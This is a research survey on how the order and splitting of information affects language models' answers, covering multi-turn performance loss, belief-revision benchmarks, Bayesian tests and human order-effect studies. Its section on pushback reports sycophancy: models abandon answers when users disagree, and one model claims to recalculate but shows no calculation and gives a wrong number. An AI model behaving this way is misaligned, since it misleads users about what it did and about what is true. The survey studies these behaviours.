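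The models scored 39% lower, on average, when an instruction came in pieces over several messages than when the original came in one. Laban and colleagues report, in the version of their paper published at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, that listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the drop. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 over several messages. Scores dropped even though the scoring favored the longer conversations by counting the best answer the model gave at any point.

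Order doesn't explain much of the drop either. Before the main experiment, the researchers shuffled all but the first piece of the list and discarded any instruction where this cut the score to less than 80% of the original. So in the remaining tasks, the order of the details made little difference in a single prompt. Order could still matter within the conversation, where the simulated user chose the sequence. On the summary task, where each message brought new documents, 20% of citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest message, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third.

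Splitting the task also made the results much less predictable. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile) with a bad one (the 10th). Splitting lowered the score of a good run by only 16%, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. In a separate test at temperature zero, the gap was still about 30 points. Anyone testing the order of turns therefore needs to measure the repeat-run rate in conversations, because a rate from single prompts would be much too low.

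Models that answered early did worse. On the coding and math tasks, the average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, 60 when it came in the fourth fifth and 64 when it came in the last. The 64 may be inflated because a correct answer ended the conversation, which could put a successful first attempt in the final fifth. That can't explain the rise from 31 to 60, but problem difficulty might, if harder problems also lead models to guess early.

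Repeating the information at the end helped, but less than starting a new conversation. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, GPT-4o succeeded 59% of the time when the information came over several messages. This rose to 77% when the user then said that the earlier answers were wrong and listed every piece again. Given the same list in a new conversation, it succeeded 91% of the time. The repetition therefore corrected about 43% of the failures, while a new conversation would have corrected at least 78%, even if all its own failures were among the same cases. GPT-4o had all the information in both situations, so the earlier conversation must have interfered. Some of the difference may come from the pressure of being told it was wrong, although in this case the complaint was true.

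### What later studies changed

The drop is smaller in newer models, but it persists. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60% of their single-message performance, close to the original result for both. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* described new tests by Laban's team. The drop was 33% for models from GPT-5 onward, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

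Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with 627 instructions and five models. They ran the models at temperature zero and scored only the last answer. On a 100-point scale, scores dropped by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o's average drop in the original study was about 28 points, so the new setup produced a smaller drop for the same model. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7 points with the 2025 figures would therefore exaggerate the progress. Within the new study, Luna's drop is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

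The loss also extends to factual questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that each require combining several facts. Splitting the questions across several messages lowered the score by 17% when the models had no access to documents. When a search system retrieved documents for them, the loss was 11.7% if it searched using all the user's messages so far and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. In some of these systems, much of the loss came from rewording the question, which led the search to different documents. Shuffling the messages can't test the effect of order here, because later messages use phrases such as "that film" to refer to earlier ones.

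Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average drop from splitting the task. The earlier replies therefore seem to explain only a small part of the loss overall.

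That average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software tools but lowered them by 13 on coding, where earlier replies may contain useful work. On tasks with right or wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would happen on any rerun, so the researchers regenerated the final answers in 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations with and without the original replies. Removing the replies raised the average score by 36 points compared with an ordinary rerun, so rerunning alone can't explain the gain in those conversations.

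An experiment by Li and colleagues gives only limited support to the idea that the first wrong reply causes most of the damage. They took 237 conversations where splitting the task had lowered the score, replaced one reply at a time, and regenerated everything after it. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement helped. If early commitment were the main problem, the harmful replies should usually come near the start. Earlier replacements did help slightly more, but the correlation with position was weak, at −0.14.

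*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues instead that models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. Adding a mediator that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction substantially reduced the drop in performance. This result fits the explanation, but the mediator also gives the model the whole task at once, which would probably help even if the model hadn't misread the user's intent.

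### Pushback on a model's own answer

Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user against one's own judgment. Researchers often measure it by disputing a model's answer and counting how often the answer changes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026), Huang and Zhang showed how much that count leaves out. They replayed about 760,000 short conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each conversation contained a question, an answer that the model had usually written itself, a line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control left out only the pushback. The effect of a line is the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it, which removes changes that happen when the model is simply asked again. This difference measures the effect of pushback rather than the effect of turn order.

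Most of the questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. Some pushback stated the opposite opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Other pushback only disputed the answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right." These two examples had very different effects, shown here in percentage points.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute only |
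|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

How easily an opinion moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily a dispute moved it. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. The opposing opinion hardly moved Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, tested separately, changed its original answer in only two of 24,000 replays.

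A user's opposing opinion moved a model's answers about 40 points more on questions where those answers already varied between runs than on questions where the model had given the same answer all 21 times. But consistent answers could also change. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 21 times out of 21 that pouring water on a wound to clean it was acceptable, then answered that it was wrong when the user said so. The user had given no new facts or reasons to justify the change.

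The order of the options could have distorted these results, so Huang and Zhang tested it separately. For 60 questions per model, they reversed the two options in the opening question and left the model's earlier answer unchanged. This significantly changed the effect of pushback in only 5 of 60 comparisons, and by no more than 8.5 points. In the models' first answers, the option listed first had an advantage of 2.1 points. Listing the model's usual verdict first made its repeated answers 8.7 points more consistent. Because a favorable order can therefore make a model look more certain than it is, the researchers repeated their analysis of uncertain questions with a measure that balanced the two orders, and all but one of the results held.

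GPT-5-mini was the main exception. It favored the option listed first by 15.8 points when it answered freely after the pushback, and the option listed last by 23.3 points when it was asked a yes/no question. The main results average over both orders, but a test using only one order would have mixed this position bias with the effect of pressure.

A model's earlier answer also influenced its later one when nobody disputed the first. Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict that the model seldom gave as its earlier reply, then asked again without pushback. If the nine models in this test had ignored the inserted verdict, they would have contradicted it about 79% of the time. They did so only about 42% of the time, and about 31% when the verdict came with a rationale in the model's own style. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect from an early wrong reading, but Huang and Zhang controlled exactly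 what the earlier reply contained.

Moral questions don't show whether a change is an improvement, so six of the models also answered arithmetic questions. They had to follow a number through many rounds of simple operations and say whether it ended above or below a threshold. The opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's flip rate by 51 points more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Pushback usually made it redo the calculation in writing, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate rose by 17 points more for correct answers than for wrong ones. In one case, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new wrong number. A flip rate that doesn't separate correct from wrong initial answers would count both models' changes as the same behavior.

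Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) disputed eight small open models' answers to factual questions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports that the ratio of correct answers lost to wrong answers repaired depends on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, this ratio fell from 5.0 in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to 0.7 in the largest, with 14 billion. In the Llama models, it fell from 3.6 at 1 billion parameters to 1.0 at 8 billion. At a ratio near 1, pushback has little effect on overall accuracy even if it changes many answers, so a test that compares only accuracy before and after would miss most of its effect.

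## Language models tested against the rules of belief revision

A flip rate shows how often a model's verdict changes, but not which rule of reasoning the model broke. Several groups have tested whether models follow such rules by giving a model a starting point and some new information, then comparing its next answer with the one a formal theory requires. Few of these tests swap the order of anything, so they vary in how much they reveal about order.

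### The AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven language models on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios, checking their answers against six rules from AGM theory and against the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated revision. All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency). But they systematically broke Inclusion, which rules out new beliefs that don't follow from the old beliefs combined with the new information. They also broke a rule that the benchmark calls Preservation, which requires keeping the beliefs that the new information doesn't affect.

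Over successive revisions, the models often kept information that a later message had retracted and gave up beliefs unrelated to the new evidence. Two models from early 2025 that were trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. A good score on one revision is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do in a long conversation.

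A judge can break these rules without depending on order. For example, a judge that forgets the date of a meeting whenever it learns anything new breaks Preservation every time, but it ends up with the same beliefs whether it learns p and then q or q and then p. Order dependence can also occur when the rules are followed. Natural revision satisfies every AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulate, but in the valve example it keeps only the leak from the latest report, so the result depends on the order of the reports.

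Each Darwiche-Pearl postulate compares a model's beliefs after learning p and then q with its beliefs after learning q alone. None compares them with its beliefs after learning q and then p, so even a perfect score on the postulates would leave the effect of order untested.

The models scored high on the Success and Consistency rules, which suggests that swapping the order of two contradictory statements would usually reverse a model's conclusion, as AGM theory requires.

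Losing unrelated beliefs could also produce order dependence indirectly. If each new message has a 10% chance of erasing any given earlier fact, the first of five facts has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving the four later messages, while the fifth is still intact. That would favor recent evidence. Holding on to retracted information would favor old evidence, and the benchmark's main findings don't show which tendency is stronger.

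### When the user withdraws a reason

After a user withdraws evidence, the right answer is whatever the remaining evidence supports, which may be the same answer as before. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether ten open models with up to 32 billion parameters follow this rule. In one example from their simplest task, candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. B has priority, so the model answers B. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still correct because it has the highest score. In matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

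The models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. The table also includes three established reasoning tests and the results when the models wrote a brief reason before their second answer.

| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with reason |
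|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Tracking events (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On all four tasks except event tracking, the models did worse when they should have kept their answer. Writing a reason helped on all four, but some of the reasons contained the same mistake. In the candidate task, when a candidate's priority was withdrawn, some models treated that candidate as disqualified and compared only the other two.

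Instructions helped much less. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning (further training) on such cases produced large gains on the task the models were trained on and modest, uneven gains elsewhere.

The models' own earlier answers don't seem to be the main problem. When Park and colleagues blocked the end of the prompt from drawing directly on the earlier answer, accuracy in the "should stay" cases of the candidate task rose by only 0.9 points. When they blocked the original evidence, accuracy fell by 12.3 points. They caution that differences between the runs limit what these comparisons can show about causes.

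A model that is given a statement about B's priority that is later withdrawn has the same valid evidence as one that never received it, so the two should give the same answer. If they don't, the model's answer depends on its history. Order dependence is one kind of dependence on history, but this experiment doesn't measure it, because a withdrawal can't come before the statement it withdraws. Repeating the question may also have acted like pushback by suggesting that the user expected a different answer.

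### New facts for and against a conclusion

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found almost the opposite failure, in which models held on to conclusions that new facts had defeated. Their program writes conversations about two kinds of reasoning. One uses default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. The other uses categories whose members inherit properties, as robins inherit properties from birds. The names are invented words such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on what it already knows about real animals. After each new fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a hypothesis follows. A fixed procedure works out the correct answer from all the facts so far. The main test set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

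The researchers looked at turns where the model had just answered "yes". They took its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis and subtracted its accuracy when the next fact counted against it. The last column of the table shows how often a model kept its first answer when the correct answer had changed.

| Model | Gap, default rules (points) | Gap, categories (points) | Kept first answer, default rules |
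|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 1 | 7 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer on 3.5% of the turns where a new fact counted against its "yes". Sadhu and colleagues call the gap between its accuracy on supporting and opposing facts confirmation bias. But a model that always repeated "yes" would score 100% on supporting facts and 0% on opposing ones, so the gap can't show whether a model favors evidence that supports its answer or repeats that answer regardless of the evidence.

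Some models correctly labeled how the new fact affected the hypothesis but didn't update their answers to match. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the opposing facts as weakening the hypothesis, yet its answer about the hypothesis was right on only 20.3% of the same turns.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B were tested in both this study and the one on withdrawn support, so the difference in results is probably due partly to the tasks. Models tended to drop an answer when the user took back the reason for it, as in the withdrawal study, but to keep it when a new fact undermined it through a chain of rules, as in this one. In both studies, they failed to work out the answer again from the facts that still held.

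The correct answer in these conversations depends on which facts have appeared, not on their order. The program can also set that order, so it could run a clean order test. The gap doesn't test order because it compares different facts. A model that keeps its first answer despite new facts would show primacy if the early facts determined that answer, but a large gap on single turns doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its first answer. GPT-5-mini had a gap of 67 points but kept an outdated first answer only 2% of the time.

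Sadhu and colleagues did find one direct effect of order, which came from the order of two questions about the same fact. In the default-rule conversations, the researchers normally asked the model first whether the hypothesis followed and then whether the new fact had strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged. When they reversed the questions, accuracy at labeling opposing facts fell from 97% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80% to 41% for Qwen3-32B. The reversal also increased the gap from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B and from −1 to 26 for a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, which had looked unbiased only because of the original question order.

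### The martingale property

Bayes' rule also limits how a belief may change over time, even when nobody knows the correct answer. A person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, which is called the martingale property. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having the flu, and expects a test to move that to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The average is 60%, which matches the doctor's current belief. If the average were 70%, the doctor would already have reason to move to 70%.

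Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, brought this test to language models. They gave Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simple simulated data from known processes, such as coin flips, and had the models continue the sequence. Given the same observed data, a model's prediction for the next item should match its average prediction for an item further on:

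P(item n + 1 = z | first n items) = P(item n + k = z | first n items)

The property held for short continuations but failed in some settings for longer ones, where the predictions drifted. The models were in effect learning from data they had generated. Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the property, the forecast for the trial can depend on which patient's result it fills in first.

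A model is exchangeable if it gives a sequence the same probability however its items are arranged. An exchangeable model always has the martingale property, so a violation proves that the model gives at least one sequence a different probability when the items are rearranged. The model might still reach the same verdict after reading the same evidence in two orders. Two invented coin forecasters show the difference. The table gives each one's probability that the next flip is heads.

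| Flips so far | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 90% | 70% |
| Tails | 50% | 30% |
| Heads, then tails | 60% | 42% |
| Tails, then heads | 60% | 58% |

Forecaster A violates the martingale property because its forecast for heads starts at 50%, but it expects that forecast to be 70% after one flip. It gives "heads, then tails" a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, and "tails, then heads" 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But after one head and one tail, it forecasts 60% whichever came first.

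Forecaster B moves its forecast 40% of the way toward 100% after heads and 40% of the way toward 0% after tails. From 70%, it expects to move to 82% with probability 0.7 and to 42% with probability 0.3, an average of 70%. It satisfies the martingale property at every step, yet its forecast after one head and one tail depends on which came last. Passing a martingale test therefore doesn't rule out order dependence.

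Later work has tested models on more ordinary tasks. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while it could see its earlier answers. In their example, the model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independently generated answers at the start removed much of the drift. The researchers note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. The model also received no evidence between answers, so the result doesn't directly show whether the order of evidence matters.

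*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons. The score is the slope of a line fitted to the change in belief against the starting belief, and it should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall. Positive scores were widespread across models in event forecasting, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. Where the correct answer was known, they were associated with lower accuracy. A separate language model estimated each belief from the written reasoning. Random errors in its estimates of the starting belief would push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores.

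Early evidence might also have extra influence on a model with a positive score, if it sets the direction in which the model leans. That would be primacy, but only a test with the evidence reordered could confirm it.

### Beliefs compared with Bayes' rule, turn by turn

When the correct probability is known, researchers can check each step against it. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models to state a belief before and after seeing new evidence, then compared the second answer with the correct update of the first. The two differed by as much as 30% on average, and strong models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task also updated inconsistently.

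*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked the beliefs of seven open models over longer conversations. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per message, and predicted the next flip after each. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). *BayesBench* rotated the answer options and averaged the results to keep position bias out of the measurements.

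All the models usually moved in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far toward 0% or 100%. A model can overshoot without being order dependent. For example, a model that squared the correct odds would turn 75% into 90% whatever the order of the flips.

Samanta and colleagues also put the same flips into a single prompt. The small models' beliefs sometimes followed a visibly different path than when the flips came in separate messages, and the difference was smaller in larger models. Since the order of the flips stayed the same, dividing them into messages caused the difference. When a user described a personal conflict, models also sided with the user more if they replied along the way than if they only read the same account.

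### An equation for the order effect

In September 2026, Kawada and Kellis, in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed an equation that predicts the size of an order effect. Under Bayes' rule, an independent message with strength f adds f to the log-odds. In their model, the message also shrinks or magnifies whatever the judge believed before, by a weight w:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + f

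Let L be the starting log-odds, and let two messages have strengths f₁ and f₂. Applying the equation twice gives:

- message 1 first: w(wL + f₁) + f₂ = w²L + wf₁ + f₂
- message 2 first: w(wL + f₂) + f₁ = w²L + wf₂ + f₁

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the starting belief and leaves a gap of (1 − w)(f₂ − f₁). If w is 1, the gap is zero and the judge behaves like a Bayesian. If w is below 1, the later message has more influence because it has not been multiplied by w. If w were above 1, the earlier message would have more influence, an effect called primacy.

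Suppose w = 0.5, the starting odds are even, and two messages have strengths +2 and −2 in natural logarithms. If the supporting message comes first, the final log-odds are 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, a probability of about 0.27. If it comes last, they are +1, or about 0.73. A Bayesian ends at 0.5 either way. The discounting compounds, so after five messages the first counts for a sixteenth as much as the last. When both messages have strength +2, order makes no difference, but the final log-odds are 3 instead of the Bayesian 4.

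Kawada and Kellis measured w mainly on arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, where the correct answer is 127 and a message might give 137. Before showing the model any message, they recorded the probability it assigned to various wrong answers. They then measured how strongly those initial log-odds carried over after a message proposed one of the answers. By their standard, a Bayesian would carry them over in full, with a weight of 1.

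Across nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-4B to 0.64 for Llama-3.3-70B. It also depended on the apparent source of the answer, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 for a user and from 0 to 0.44 for a software tool. For Gemma-4-E4B, the weight was 0.60 for a user's message and 0.00 for a tool's, so its earlier preference had no effect after a tool report. In word problems, logic and physics, the weights were between 0.13 and 0.69.

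A Bayesian judge could also produce a weight below 1, so such a weight doesn't by itself establish order dependence. Suppose a judge expects a calculator to make the mistakes that the judge finds tempting. A report of a tempting wrong answer is then weaker evidence, because the judge would expect to see it even if the true answer were different. In Kawada and Kellis's formula for a Bayesian, this lowers the measured weight below 1. The judge would still reach the same final belief in both orders, provided the two sources erred independently.

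To test the effect of order, the researchers sent two messages in both orders on 300 problems per model. The table gives the gap between the results of the two orders as a share of the difference in strength between the messages. The predicted share is 1 − w, where w is measured on the same problems.

| Model | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.39 |
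| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The later message had more influence in all nine models, as the equation predicts, but the gap in influence was always smaller than predicted. The three Llama models have the smallest predicted gaps but the largest measured ones, so the weight from a single message is a poor guide to which models depend most on order. Expecting shared mistakes could explain part of the mismatch, because it lowers the weight without creating a gap. Using one weight for both users and tools may also explain some of it.

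For messages with strengths +2 and −2 and even starting odds, a measured gap of 0.08 would correspond to final probabilities of about 46% and 54%, and a gap of 0.44 to about 29% and 71%. This conversion assumes the results also hold for weak evidence. The messages in the experiment were much stronger, and a single message typically multiplied the odds of its proposed answer by more than a thousand.

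Another limit of the equation appears when messages are repeated. Most of the models largely ignored identical copies of a tool report, much as a person should when a second observation is subject to the same errors as the first. One false report moved Llama-3.1-8B's log-odds by 15.5 on average, and eight identical reports moved them by 14.9. If each copy counted as new evidence, the report's influence should have kept increasing for a while.

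### Whether the rules apply at all

All these tests treat a model's answers as expressions of its beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) consider the objection that models have no beliefs. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but something without beliefs, such as a toaster, is arational because rules about beliefs don't apply to it. If those rules don't apply to language models either, their failures on these tests aren't failures of rationality.

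According to this objection, a model trained only to predict text may represent the world internally, but none of its internal states are beliefs. A belief is defective whenever it is false, and not every representation is held to that standard. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if it isn't true, whereas someone who believes it does. The model's internal states are judged by how well they help to predict the text, so a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better.

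Hofweber and colleagues accept that this argument has force, but reply that it covers only models trained purely on text prediction. Developers usually train a model further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the ratings reward truthfulness, then truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the rules of coherence apply to some language models but not others.

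A critic could use the same argument against this reply. People reward answers that look true to them, so a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as a truth, and truth may again be only a means to something else. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, avoids much of this difficulty because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so it supports a claim about beliefs most directly in those subjects.

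Consistency may also be part of what it takes to have beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) lists some logical consistency, along with sensitivity to new information, among the properties of anything that has beliefs. A model that is inconsistent enough might then have no beliefs, rather than irrational ones. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) likewise doubts that language models have coherent beliefs to revise. It also notes that AGM theory covers only full belief, in which a judge either accepts a statement or doesn't, while a language model produces probabilities.

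Another experiment by Kawada and Kellis shows how hard it can be to say what a model believes. They gave twelve models logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution that broke at least one of the puzzle's conditions. Qwen3-32B rejected every solution when asked to check them, but adopted every one when asked to solve the same puzzles with the solutions in view. Its answers don't clearly show whether it believed the solutions were valid. To avoid this issue, He and colleagues use "belief" loosely, for whatever a model's output expresses.

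Researchers can measure order dependence without settling this dispute, because it is defined by a model's verdicts, not its beliefs. The dispute matters more for predicting what a model will do. If a model had one stable belief behind all its answers, a test that revealed the belief would help to predict what the model does on other tasks. But Qwen3-32B's rejections in the checking task didn't predict its answers to the puzzles.

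## Order effects in people, and whether models share them

Psychologists measured order effects in people decades before language models existed. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which predicts when early evidence will have more influence on a person and when late evidence will. If people and language models make the same errors for the same reasons, human research can help predict what an AI judge will do. But a human reviewer who reads a case in the same order as the AI judge would also be less likely to notice its mistake.

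### The belief-adjustment model

The model represents a belief as a number from 0 to 1, which the person adjusts after each item of evidence. In evaluation mode, the person treats each item as supporting or opposing a claim, with a strength between 0 and 1:

- supporting item: new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × strength
- opposing item: new belief = old belief − α × old belief × strength

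Here β is the person's sensitivity to supporting evidence and α is their sensitivity to opposing evidence. The model also has an estimation mode for tasks such as judging an average, in which the person moves their estimate part of the way toward each new value.

An opposing item takes more away from a strong belief than from a weak one, and a supporting item adds less to it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. It makes the order matter, as in this example with both sensitivities set to 1:

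| Order of evidence | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

For any starting belief, the gap between the two orders is αβ times the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The later item always has more influence, and stronger conflicting items produce a larger gap. When every item supports the claim, each one multiplies the remaining doubt (1 − belief) by a fixed factor, so their order makes no difference. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) pointed out that auditors, who revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, should therefore show order effects only when the evidence is mixed.

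*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the predictions about conflicting evidence. People showed recency when the items conflicted, and the effect was stronger when the items were further apart in value. It persisted after training meant to help them understand the task. In *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington report more mixed results across accounting as a whole. They note that most studies looked at one influence at a time and ignored possible interactions.

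The equation that Kawada and Kellis fitted to language models differs from the belief-adjustment model in its predictions about one-sided evidence. With a weight below 1, their equation predicts a higher final belief when the stronger of two supporting items comes last, while the belief-adjustment model predicts no difference. Giving a language model two supporting items of unequal strength in both orders would therefore show which equation fits it better.

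### When people give their verdict

Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguished two response modes. In step-by-step judgment, a person gives a verdict after each item of evidence. In end-of-sequence judgment, the person gives a single verdict after all the evidence. For short, simple tasks, they predicted recency in the step-by-step mode and primacy in the end-of-sequence mode. For complex tasks such as legal cases, they predicted recency in both. They reasoned that keeping all the evidence in mind is hard, so even people who answer only at the end adjust their beliefs item by item.

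Studies of legal judgment have found both primacy and recency effects. Philip Tetlock reported in 1983 that incriminating evidence had more influence when it came first. In 1959, Norman Anderson had found that later evidence had more influence when people made a series of judgments as the evidence came in. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the response mode could explain such differences.

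The studies used a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of killing her two baby sons and cleared on appeal in 2003. The prosecution and the defense each had four items of evidence. In the first study, 81 people read the items one at a time and estimated the probability of guilt after each. Another 78 read each side's four items together and gave an estimate after each set.

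The people who judged item by item showed clear recency. Their final estimate averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defense did, and their verdicts also depended on the order. For people who judged set by set, order had no significant effect on either measure, which contradicts the prediction of recency in complex tasks.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the other side's as a set. Their final estimates averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defense last, a difference that wasn't significant. The reported test implies a margin of error of about 10 points, so the result is consistent with anything from 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency. The effect was probably smaller than the 19 points in the first study, but may not have been zero.

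Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see the evidence together build a story that accounts for all of it, as Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed, and that the story's coherence matters more than the order of the evidence. Alternatively, the way the evidence was displayed may have mattered more than the timing of the verdicts. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the item-by-item group both read and judged each piece separately.

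The participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. From these answers, Qiao and Lagnado calculated what each person should have believed next under Bayes' rule. The item-by-item group's beliefs were close to these predictions at each stage, although a significant difference remained across all the stages together. The group's order dependence therefore seems to come largely from how strong each item appeared rather than from how people combined the items. The total strength of the evidence changed with the order here, unlike in the earlier example of the closed bridge, where the strength of each report also depended on its position but the total was the same in both orders.

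Order had no significant effect on the people who judged set by set, but they followed Bayes' rule less closely. When the defense came last, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, while Bayes' rule gave 0.63 from their own estimates of the evidence.

### Guilt ratings from people and two GPT models

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with people. The human results came from a 2025 study by Wojciechowski and colleagues in Poland, with about 120 participants who included judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training. The participants read simplified versions of real Polish criminal cases. Each of the six cases had a statement of the charges, a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence, and the researchers varied the order of the last two.

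The participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, they also gave a rating after the first part of the evidence. Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of the same cases to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. Each model produced 720 final ratings, compared with 715 from people. The table shows the averages.

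| Judge | Rating requested | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Halfway and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
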